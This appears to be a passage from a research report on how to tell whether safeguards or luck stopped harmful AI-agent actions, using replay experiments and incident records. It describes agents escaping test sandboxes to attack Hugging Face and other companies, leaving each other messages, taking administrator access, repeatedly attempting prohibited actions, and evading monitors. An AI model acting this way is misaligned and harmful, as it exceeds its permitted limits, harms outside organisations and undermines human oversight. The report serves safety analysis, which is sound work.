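The state of controls that the request never reached is the hardest of these to recover, because nothing happens to those controls during the run. The payment system writes an entry when it refuses a request, but the filter blocked this request first, so the payment system wrote nothing. If someone renews the credential the next morning and the system stores only the current expiry date, no record remains that the expired credential would also have stopped the payment. A company can't record everything that might have stopped a payment, but it can list the controls between its agent and its money and have its software save the state of each one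 whenever any of them blocks something.

Timestamps from different machines may not show the true order of events. If the filter's clock and the payment system's clock differ by two seconds, events logged half a second apart could have happened in either order. A request number sent with the payment avoids this problem. If the payment system keeps a complete log and has no entry for that number, the request never arrived.

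An agent's log normally can't show what the operator knew. Evidence of that is in test reports, alerts and staff messages, and it has to date from before the run. If a company tests a filter the day after a fraud, the result can show that the filter works, but not that the company had any reason to think so when it relied on the filter.

Applying the fragility view also requires records of runs in which nothing went wrong. A filter's miss rate is the number of forged invoices it let through divided by the number it received, including those it blocked without anyone noticing.

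### Attempts and boundaries

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a model for counting averted failures alongside those that were not averted. In the model, a run is a series of attempts, up to a fixed budget. It can end in three ways: the agent completes its task within its limits, stops safely (by giving up or asking a person), or escapes, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside those limits. A monitor that shuts runs down adds a fourth ending. A blocked attempt, in which the agent tries to act outside its limits and a boundary prevents it, does not end the run, so the agent can try again.

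In statistics, a hazard is the chance that something happens at a given step if the process has lasted that long. The hazards here compete, since a run that stops safely at the third attempt can't escape at the fourth. The escape hazard is a product of two chances:

*chance of escape = chance of an out-of-bounds attempt × chance that the boundary lets it through*

If all the hazards stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is:

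*(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)*

Here *e* is the escape hazard and *h* is the chance per attempt that the run ends in any way at all.

Suppose the purchasing agent has to pay a supplier whom company rules forbid it to pay, so it can't finish the task without breaking the rules. It tries to get around the rule at 20% of steps, and the boundary lets through 5% of those attempts, so the escape hazard is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% per step. If the agent never gives up, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps. If it also has a 9% chance at each step of stopping to ask someone, the chance of an escape falls to 10%, even though the boundary is no stronger and the agent is just as likely to try to break the rule at each step.

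An escape rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. In Bouke's example, an agent has ten attempts and is as likely to escape as to finish properly on each one. It escapes in about 9% of runs if both chances are 1%, and in about 45% if both are 10%.

Bouke warns that the product does not separate the agent's contribution to an escape from the environment's. An agent may try more often after a block, or may pick a route that the boundary doesn't cover, so each chance can depend on the other. If an agent also hides some of its actions from a monitor that only watches, the log will undercount both attempts and escapes.

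### Twenty-three attempts and three successes

For most experiments, nobody can calculate separately how likely a model is to attempt a prohibited action and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Bouke found one exception, Ivanov's 2025 paper *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*. In it, one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3.

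The agent attempted the action in 23 of 25 runs (92%), and the boundary let through 3 of those 23 attempts (13%). A report that counted only successes would contain just one figure, 3 of 25 runs (12%). Another agent could produce the same 12% by attempting the action in only 3 of 25 runs against a boundary that stopped nothing. The first agent's operator depends heavily on the boundary, since up to 92% of runs could succeed if it failed, while the second agent's operator depends on the agent's restraint.

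These figures count runs, and one run can contain many attempts. If each of the 23 runs had contained five independent attempts, a boundary that let through about 3% of single attempts would have produced the same three successes. With 20 attempts per run, that boundary would fail in about 43% of runs. The sample is also small, so the true share of such runs that succeed could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 34%.

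The 13% also does not show what stopped the other 20 runs. In Bouke's model, "the boundary held" covers a filter that recognised the action, a credential that happened to have expired, and any other obstacle. Hypothetically, a filter might have stopped 15 of the 20 and an expired credential the other five. Renewing the credential would then raise successes from 3 to 8, and the rate from 12% to 32%. Measuring how often a boundary holds is much better than counting only the harm, but an operator still has to record which part of the boundary held.

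Bouke found both attempt and success rates for only one other evaluation, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley. In that evaluation, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the boundary failed in half of the runs where the model attempted them.

### What evaluations and incident reports leave out

Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents, all from January 2025 to September 2026, to see whether each contained the information the model needs.

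| Did the evaluation do this? | Fully | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |
| Count a safe stop as an outcome of its own | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| Distinguish running out of budget from failing | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Release step-by-step records | 20 | 6 | 33 | 43 |

No evaluation met every condition. The closest was by Xu and Wu, who released 840 runs with both attempted and successful prohibited calls but had no category for an agent that chose to stop.

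The incident reports contain even less about averted failures. In 20 of the 22, an action had an effect outside the agent's limits, and the other two were designed experiments that kept the effects inside a test environment. The reports don't give the number of attempts that a boundary blocked before one got through, so an estimate of the boundary's strength based on them would count only its failures.

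They also contain little information about why agents stopped or kept going. Thirteen of the 22 record that the agent continued rather than stopping, and five don't record whether it stopped. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command, which failed because of a misconfiguration, and it then tried to give up seven more times. A log of only the final outcome would show that the agent never stopped, but would omit that it had tried to and that the software hadn't responded.

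To fill these gaps, Bouke proposes one record per attempt, covering what happened, whether an out-of-bounds action took effect, whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software let it stop. These records would be useful for estimating rates, as intended, but they would not settle what averted a particular failure. If company rules allow payments only to accounts on the approved list, all five versions of the purchasing agent's payment are coded as blocked attempts, including the harmless payment to a genuine supplier. Bouke's separate list for incident reports covers what let an action through, but not what stopped one. An operator could fix this by adding two fields, one for the control that acted and one for the state of the controls behind it.

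The audit's counts are rough. Bouke designed the model, chose questions that suit it, and searched without claiming to find everything. A second person independently checked a sample of 30 evaluations, and the two agreed only 73% to 77% of the time on three of the distinctions, including whether an evaluation separated blocked attempts from successful ones. Bouke then rechecked 50 of the evaluations against the originals, but 52 have still been read only once. Evaluations that didn't mention a distinction were also counted as "no", so some researchers may have data they never reported. Still, counting every partial answer as a yes raises the 11 only to 23, less than a quarter of the total.

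### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion did harm, but it could have been worse, so we can ask what stopped it from going further, just as we would for a failure that was averted entirely.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, far more than outside investigators usually get. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and an unknown share broke off early. About 7% contained some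 falsified records.

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the runs, because so many ended together and the investigators had not seen agents discuss a time when many budgets would run out. Two batches of agents with different start times stopped then, which also makes an ordinary time limit less likely. The investigators did not examine the ends of these transcripts to confirm their guess, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation.

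The operator's own account does not supply the missing information. The table of key events in OpenAI's technical report has no entry for the mass stop, and its first entry for responders stopping these runs is dated 19 July.

The end of the intrusion is better documented. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week. The company's later timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. The transcripts also show that the remaining agents lost access that day. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The intrusion therefore continued for more than 36 hours after the mass stop.

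It is tempting to conclude that Hugging Face's safeguard ended the attack. It did end the access of the agents that were still active. But many of the attackers had already gone, including the most important coordinators, and the reason they had gone decides how much of the rest was luck. There are at least three possibilities:

- Someone at OpenAI, or an automatic control against runaway agents, ended the runs. OpenAI's own safeguard would then deserve part of the credit.
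- A server crashed or restarted. That would be luck.
- The runs hit a limit that OpenAI had set to save computing power. Like the expired credential, the limit would have been there by design, but not to prevent this harm.

All three could look the same in a transcript, which just stops. If the end of a transcript is missing, an investigator can't even be sure that the agent stopped when the text did.

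The gap also affects how much credit Hugging Face deserves. Under the but-for test, its cut made a difference if the intrusion would otherwise have continued, and it probably would have for a while. It is harder to say whether the cut alone would have been enough. If all the agents had still been running, it might have locked them all out at once, or the larger group might have found another way in during those 36 hours. The fall in activity on 12 July isn't a reliable measure of the mass stop's effect, because the agents were also finding little in Hugging Face's systems that helped with their tasks. The software that schedules such runs may have recorded why each one ended, and those records would be more useful for settling this than further reading of the transcripts.

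The evidence is better for the fortuity test, which depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test. These agents were using an internal software repository to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it had identified, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

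OpenAI evidently believed that its repairs were enough to contain the agents, and it was wrong. Under the standard drawn from Scheuermann, control requires correct beliefs, so OpenAI left Hugging Face's safety to chance unless the stop on 12 July came from a control that it knew about and had reason to rely on. A useful record would also list who knew what and when, because a single entry for "what the operator knew" can be too simple. In this case, the responders had seen the messages in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance in early July.

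### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers logs and incident reports in separate articles, which treat averted harm differently. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify situations where the system may present a risk. A blocked action can be such an event, so this duty extends to averted harm. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

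For most systems, though, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. A company could comply without recording the state of controls that the run never reached, or what its staff knew beforehand. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, mainly those in certain regulated products and those for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. An agent that pays invoices would usually fall outside these categories.

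None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

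Article 73 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, such as deaths or serious property damage, but not of averted failures. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents since August 2025. California's definition of a critical safety incident is broader and includes some averted failures that neither duty covers.

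The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. This exemption matters for agents because only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened in deployment. The rest came from evaluations, training and internal tests.

Article 73 requires the supplier to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the supplier may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction would help anyone trying to explain an averted failure, but it does not apply when the harm was averted. If an expired credential had stopped a forged invoice, for example, a company could renew the credential and overwrite the only record of its expiry.

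## Replaying a recorded run to test what would have happened

The but-for test requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which even a complete log doesn't record. An operator can try to find out with a replay, restoring a recorded run to an earlier point and letting the agent continue, either unchanged or with one thing altered, such as the payment filter switched off. Resampling means continuing many times from the same point to see how often each outcome follows. Researchers have mostly used these methods to find out why agents fail at ordinary tasks, so using them on a harm that never happened takes some adjustment.

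### What a judge can find by reading

A cheaper method is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step went wrong. The best-known test of such judges is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs in which people marked the decisive step, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy on this benchmark at about 14%. Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 52.4% on the benchmark's shorter runs, which average nine steps, and 39.3% on the longer ones, which average 29.

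These scores measure agreement with an annotator, who may be wrong. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by causing the failures itself. It replays successful runs up to a chosen step and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the 12,326 runs in which the error turned success into failure. Each injected error therefore passes the but-for test.

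Many natural failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to check 596 failures of customer-service agents. The agent took an action that put its goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In most of the others, it stopped too early, and the label marked the step where it stopped. A rule that always picks the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels in their data, but did little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm.

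Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared judges with replay. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent from many points in each run, and measured its chance of success from each point, using about 331 continuations per run. Four judge models gave 188 answers, and only seven named the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance of success did not fall at all at 66% of the steps the judges picked. Two of the judges also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. Reading a run works better for broader questions. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

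A judge would have even less evidence in the case of the filter and its backup. The transcript includes "blocked, payee not approved" but nothing about the expired credential, so the judge would probably credit the filter with saving the money.

### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah models a run with the same kind of structural causal model that Halpern uses, except that the agent's choices involve chance. At each step, the agent has a state made up of its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far. It picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on this state, and the environment returns a result. At the end, a scoring rule scores the outcome between 0 and 1. For the purchasing agent, the score could be 1 if it asked to pay the fraudster and 0 if it didn't.

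The investigator picks a step, makes one of five changes there, and lets the agent decide everything afterwards afresh:

- draw the action again from the same model in the same state;
- force a particular action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the history that the agent sees;
- swap in a different model from that step onwards.

Most of the method relies on drawing again. The investigator keeps all earlier actions as recorded, redraws one step, runs the agent to the end many times, and compares the share of bad outcomes with what actually happened. Suppose the purchasing agent asked to pay the fraudster, and resampling each step gives these results:

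| Step drawn again | Reruns in which the agent asks to pay the fraudster |
| --- | --- |
| Opens the invoice | 30% |
| Looks up the order | 30% |
| Concludes that the invoice is genuine | 30% |
| Asks to pay | 100% |

Redrawing an early step also redraws the conclusion that comes later, which is the only reason the first three steps seem equally important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than sampling error could explain. In this run, that step, the point of commitment, is the agent's conclusion that the invoice is genuine. After that, the agent was going to ask for the payment anyway.

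To test the rule, Shah built an artificial three-step model in which the middle step decided the outcome. The rule identified that step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect. Real runs can be harder, because the chance of success may fall gradually over many steps, as it did in 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues studied. Shah's rule would still select a single step in such a run. Which step it selected would depend partly on the number of reruns, because more reruns can detect smaller effects later in the run.

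None of the five changes removes a safeguard. An investigator could replace the result "blocked" with "sent" and watch what the agent does next, but that assumes the payment would have gone through without the filter. To test that assumption, the investigator has to switch off the filter in a copy of the payment system and see whether the copy sends the money.

### Sharing credit between steps

Testing one step at a time gives wrong results when steps interact. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide what a group achieves among its members. Members join the group one at a time, and each member's value is the difference it makes on joining, averaged over every possible order. In Shah's version, the members are steps. Steps that have joined keep their recorded actions, and the agent samples new actions for the rest.

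In Shah's second artificial model, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. The outcome is bad in 9% of runs if neither step keeps its recorded mistake, 30% if one does, and 100% if both do. Keeping one mistake therefore adds 21 percentage points, and keeping the other as well adds 70. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each step gets 45.5 points, or 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Redrawing one step at a time would instead give 91 points to the earlier step and 70 to the later one, a total of 161 when there are only 91 points to divide.

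To assess a safeguard, the investigator has to change this version so that it compares the safeguard switched on with the safeguard switched off. A filter with fixed rules will block the same request every time, so redrawing it does nothing and its Shapley value would always be zero.

### Two safeguards that each suffice

Either of the two reviewers can stop the forged invoice by rejecting it, so removing only one doesn't change the outcome. In the Shapley calculation, the first reviewer added saves the $20,000 and the second saves nothing more. Each reviewer comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

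The equal split follows from two rules built into the method. The shares must add up to the whole effect, and members that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares. The split would be the same if one reviewer had studied the invoice for an hour and the other had rejected it without looking, so it is not a finding about the reviewers. The filter and the expired credential would also get equal shares, even though the payment never reached the credential.

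One half can even describe opposite situations:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Two reviewers who can each reject a payment | An alarm, and a cut-off that works only when the alarm sounds |
| Loss if the company removes one | None | $20,000 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Giving each safeguard half the credit is a convention. The experiment measures what happens with both safeguards, with each alone and with neither, and the Shapley value reduces these results to one number per safeguard. That number is useful when two departments have to split a bill, but the company can't tell from it what is safe to remove.

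The same problem arises when safeguards are unreliable. Suppose the filter misses one forgery in 100, a reviewer behind it misses one in five, and their mistakes are independent. The filter alone saves the money 99% of the time, the reviewer alone 80%, and the two together 99.8%. The reviewer's Shapley value is 40.4 percentage points, or $8,080 for each $20,000 forgery. But the reviewer saves an average of only $160 per forgery if the company is certain to keep the filter, and $16,000 if the company is about to drop it. The Shapley value is the average of these two figures, so it is wrong for both decisions.

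### Comparing each change with a placebo

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. A language model writes three corrected versions of a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The paper cites Halpern and Pearl as inspiration, but its score is closer to the but-for test because everything after the changed step runs again. Halpern's definition can hold later events fixed, so it can credit a filter with preventing a failure even if a backup would have prevented it too.

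CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but it re-executed runs on only one of its four benchmarks, which tested programming. On the other three, a model predicted what would have happened, so those results still depend on judgment.

Even a real re-execution can mislead, because an agent may succeed on a second try by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens, using 62 failed runs from a simulated back office where agents handled tasks such as refunds and product recalls. When they restarted runs at random steps and repeated the agent's original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore pair every correction with a placebo that repeats the original action at the same step, and count only the difference in success rate. The corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

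The same method can measure how much a safeguard achieves. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis had models supervise recorded runs step by step. A supervisor could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure and raised their success rate by 30.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in only 59 but raised it by 45.5 points, so ranking the two by number of interventions would have put them in the wrong order. The supervisors also intervened in some of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, but this changed the results by less than a point, so most of those interventions look like bogus prevention.

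A company testing its filter needs a similar comparison. If the agent asks to pay the fraudster in only 30% of reruns, a rerun with the filter off may end without a loss just because the agent didn't ask that time. The company can avoid this by starting each rerun just after the agent sent its request, so that the request is always the same.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

Replay also assumes that the operator has restored everything that matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. They saved the environment in 24 states and compared what happened next in the original process and in restored copies. A fixed script replaced the AI model, so the model could not cause any differences.

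The copies had identical digital fingerprints and behaved exactly alike in all 24 states. But they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Software takes "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the original run had already used part of it. The saved copies did not include the run's position in that sequence, so they started again from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original.

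The final outcomes never differed, because the script retried failed calls up to ten times. An investigator who compared only outcomes would not have noticed the fault. The fault matters more for averted failures, since the timing of a tool failure may be what stopped the harm. Suppose the payment system timed out just as the agent sent the fraudster's payment, and the agent gave up. In a replay at a different position in the sequence, the payment could go through.

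Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed earlier replay methods and found no reported figure for how closely restored runs matched the originals. They propose making such a figure standard. Shen and colleagues did check each step against the recording and could reproduce 70 of 94 runs. They excluded the other 24, which had printed values that changed from run to run. Excluding such runs is sensible for studying typical failures, but it could easily remove a failure that was averted only by an accident of timing.

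### Why a hosted model does not repeat itself

The AI model also adds randomness. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program called a sampler draws one. Operators can often reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the sampler always pick the most likely token.

This doesn't guarantee the same text twice. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. Shah notes that some of the most advanced models don't let users set the temperature.

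Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company. None of four comparable calls gave the same answer twice, whereas all 34 did on a system they controlled. Four calls are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an operator can't assume exact repetition.

### This run and runs like it

If an operator can't repeat a run exactly, they can still resample it and report how often each outcome follows. Those frequencies describe runs like this one, but they may not show what would have happened in this particular run.

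Suppose a company's instructions warn the agent about forged invoices. In tests on similar forgeries, the agent asks a person before paying in 80% of cases with the warning and 50% without it. In the rest, it pays without asking. In the run under investigation, the agent had the warning and asked. Resampling without the warning gives a 50% chance that it would have paid, but this ignores that the agent did ask.

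As with the payment filter's loss rates, the test results alone can't determine whether the agent would have paid. Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity only put the chance between 37.5% and 62.5%.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, get a definite answer by controlling the sampler. Their method, called Gumbel-max, gives each token a random number and picks the token with the highest total:

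*score = log(probability of the token) + random number*

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token's chance of winning exactly equals its probability. To find out what would have happened after a change, the operator makes the change and reuses the same random numbers. Suppose A and B are the only possible tokens, A won with a 60% chance, and the change raises its chance to 70%. A wins again with the same random numbers, whereas a fresh draw might pick B.

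In the warning example, if we treat the agent's decision as a choice between two tokens, Gumbel-max gives the lower figure of 37.5% for runs of this kind, and with the saved random numbers it gives a yes or no for this particular run. But Chatzi and colleagues point out that other samplers can produce the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. This yes or no is therefore a fact about the run only if the operator's sampler used Gumbel-max and the operator saved the random numbers or the means to regenerate them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) describes how to infer plausible numbers from the text afterwards, but the method assumes a Gumbel-max sampler. If the run used a different sampler, the answer would depend partly on the investigator's choice to assume Gumbel-max.

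Keeping the same random numbers may also preserve the token an agent chose but not what the choice meant. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. If an agent cautiously chose option 2 in the first scene, reusing its random numbers makes it more likely to choose option 2 in the second, where that is the bold choice. They suggest carrying over the meaning of the choice (cautious or bold) instead of the token, which requires someone to decide which categories of meaning to use.

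The operator can test the filter without rerunning the model, because the agent's request is already on record and the filter and payment system follow fixed rules. The operator can send the same request through copies of both, with the filter turned off. The model's randomness matters only if the payment fails again and the agent might try another route.

### Real payments, real people and retired models

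An investigator replaying a real incident needs a simulated payment system, because a replay on the real one could pay a fraudster $20,000. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope, Canale and Soulis built their back office entirely in software, and Shen and colleagues cut their agents off from the network.

The result of the replay can depend on the simulation. If the simulation accepts every request, the replay without the filter ends in a loss, and the filter appears to have prevented it. If the simulation includes the expired credential, the payment fails even without the filter, and the filter appears to have made no difference. The replay can't show which simulation is right. That requires knowing when the credential expired, so replay can't make up for a missing record of the controls that the run never reached.

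People are harder to simulate than payment systems. In the AISI incident, an investigator could recreate the agent's situation but could not return the maintainer to the moment before the refusal. Showing the same code to other maintainers would help estimate how often people refuse it, but it would not show what this maintainer would have done without the public warning about malware.

Finally, the original model may no longer be available. Replaying the run with a newer one, the last of Shah's five changes, shows only what the newer model would do. Canale and Soulis looked for consistent failures by two models on the same kind of task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 usable failures on the first 20 tasks, while the stronger Qwen 3.8 Flash produced none on 70. An operator who replayed a DeepSeek run with Qwen and saw no harm would be wrong to conclude that the original run had never been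 dangerous.

An operator can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, for as long as it likes. Access to a hosted model depends on the developer, which may still be able to resample a model that customers can no longer use, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. If the model is permanently unavailable, the operator can still run the recorded request through a copy of the filter and the payment system, but can no longer measure how often the agent would have made that request.

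## Re-running real incidents: Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far to test the role of luck by re-running incidents. It covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, Anthropic had given an agent an exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the internet open. Anthropic had also switched off its filters against cyberattacks, as it usually does for such tests.

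All four incidents did some harm, but each could have gone further, so we can still ask what stopped it.

| Model | What ended the run or limited the harm |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | A public software registry removed the agent's malicious package within an hour. The run later timed out while the agent was preparing another. |
| Opus 4.7 | The company's server stopped responding. |
| Internal research model | The agent recognised a real company and stopped. |
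| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The agent used up its token budget. |

The registry's security system removed the package, so the removal was a safeguard, though not one of Anthropic's. Fifteen machines had installed the package by then. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages, so ordinary users seem to have been unaffected. The timeout and the token budget were luck, because nobody designed them to stop an attack, and the same is probably true of the server. Anthropic did not intervene in any of the runs and found the incidents afterwards by searching old transcripts.

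### The agent that stopped

The internal research model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the internet, tested whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then attacked neighbouring systems and got into one. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

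Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated it as encouraging that the newest of the three models involved had stopped unprompted. This was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see, and neither of the other two models had shown it. However, Anthropic warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

For the September assessment, Anthropic restored the transcript to action 1,238 and repeatedly let the same model continue for up to ten actions. A Claude model simulated the results of the agent's commands, so the replays did not touch any real system. The agent backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been "a lucky outcome". Anthropic does not report how many replays it ran.

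Further replays changed what the agent saw, or wrote the opening of its reasoning for it:

| Change at action 1,238 | Replays in which the agent backed off |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.5% |
| A fictitious company replaces the real one | 0% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with neutral text | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the target is real | 100% |

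The other two openings had large effects even compared with the neutral text, which served as a placebo. The agent reliably stopped once its reasoning contained the conclusion that the target was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion on its own, even when it could see the company's name.

How lucky the stop was depends on how long the agent would have had to change course. If the agent has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its later decisions mostly repeat its earlier ones, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. Replays of 100 actions would help distinguish them, because about 43% of the replays would end in a stop in the first case and not many more than 5.5% in the second.

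Anthropic also chose action 1,238 because the agent had stopped there. The attack had lasted more than 450 actions by then, and one unlikely stop somewhere in a run that long is not very surprising. The low stopping rate at that point therefore doesn't show that the attack would have continued indefinitely.

### What the four views say about the stop

By the but-for test, the agent's decision to back off limited the harm, because the attack continued in most replays. The agent never backed off in replays where the company was fictitious, so the real name's probability of necessity is close to 1, even though seeing the name was rarely enough to make it do so.

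The Halpern–Pearl definition credits the decision even if a time limit would have ended the run later, as it did for Mythos 5.

Under the fortuity test, Anthropic left the outcome to chance, because it did not know that the agent was on the internet and had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its limits. On the fragility view, the stop was lucky, at least over the next ten actions.

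The agent's training may still count as a safeguard, because developers train models to avoid harming outsiders and this agent stopped for the reason such training is meant to teach. If so, the training resembles a payment filter that catches about one forgery in 18 and happened to catch this one.

### The agent that could not leave

By contrast, the early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task because Anthropic had misconfigured the exit command. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so the exercise was impossible. It reached outside systems only after its first attempt to exit had failed.

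If the exit had worked, the run would almost certainly have ended before anyone outside was harmed. We can conclude this without resampling the model, because the agent's choice is on record and a working exit would have carried it out. This evidence is stronger than what Anthropic has for the internal research model, where the answer depends on what an unpredictable agent would have chosen.

However, the agent gave up because the task was impossible, not to spare a real company. Only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party. A working exit would have prevented the harm even if the agent never noticed it.

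Anthropic tested a similar exit on the internal research model. It rewrote the instructions to let the agent end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The agent then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When Anthropic started the replays later, while the agent was considering whether the internet was real, the agent gave up within ten turns in 40% of them. These tests added both the exit and the promise of no penalty, so they don't show which mattered more. But the early exit worked far more reliably than the agent's recognition that a company was real.

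Ranking these two agents by outcome alone would put the one that stopped ahead of the one that carried on. That order is wrong for deciding what to fix, because the first agent only narrowly stopped and the second had tried to leave before the damage began.

### "Would have blocked" and "did block"

In July, Anthropic said the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked these attacks. In September it tested that claim on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The filters against cyberattacks end a session as soon as they flag a turn. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, denies dangerous actions one at a time and lets the agent continue. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, so it can raise an alarm but can't block anything.

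| Safeguard and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack filters, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of attack actions | Flags the run, but probably only because the agent had described the harm |

None of these safeguards was running during the incidents, so none affected how they ended. The results concern what would have happened if the safeguards had been running. The recorded transcript doesn't reliably show that after the first block, because a blocked agent does something else and the later recorded actions might never happen. The 66% for Mythos 5 is therefore not the share of the harm that auto mode would have prevented.

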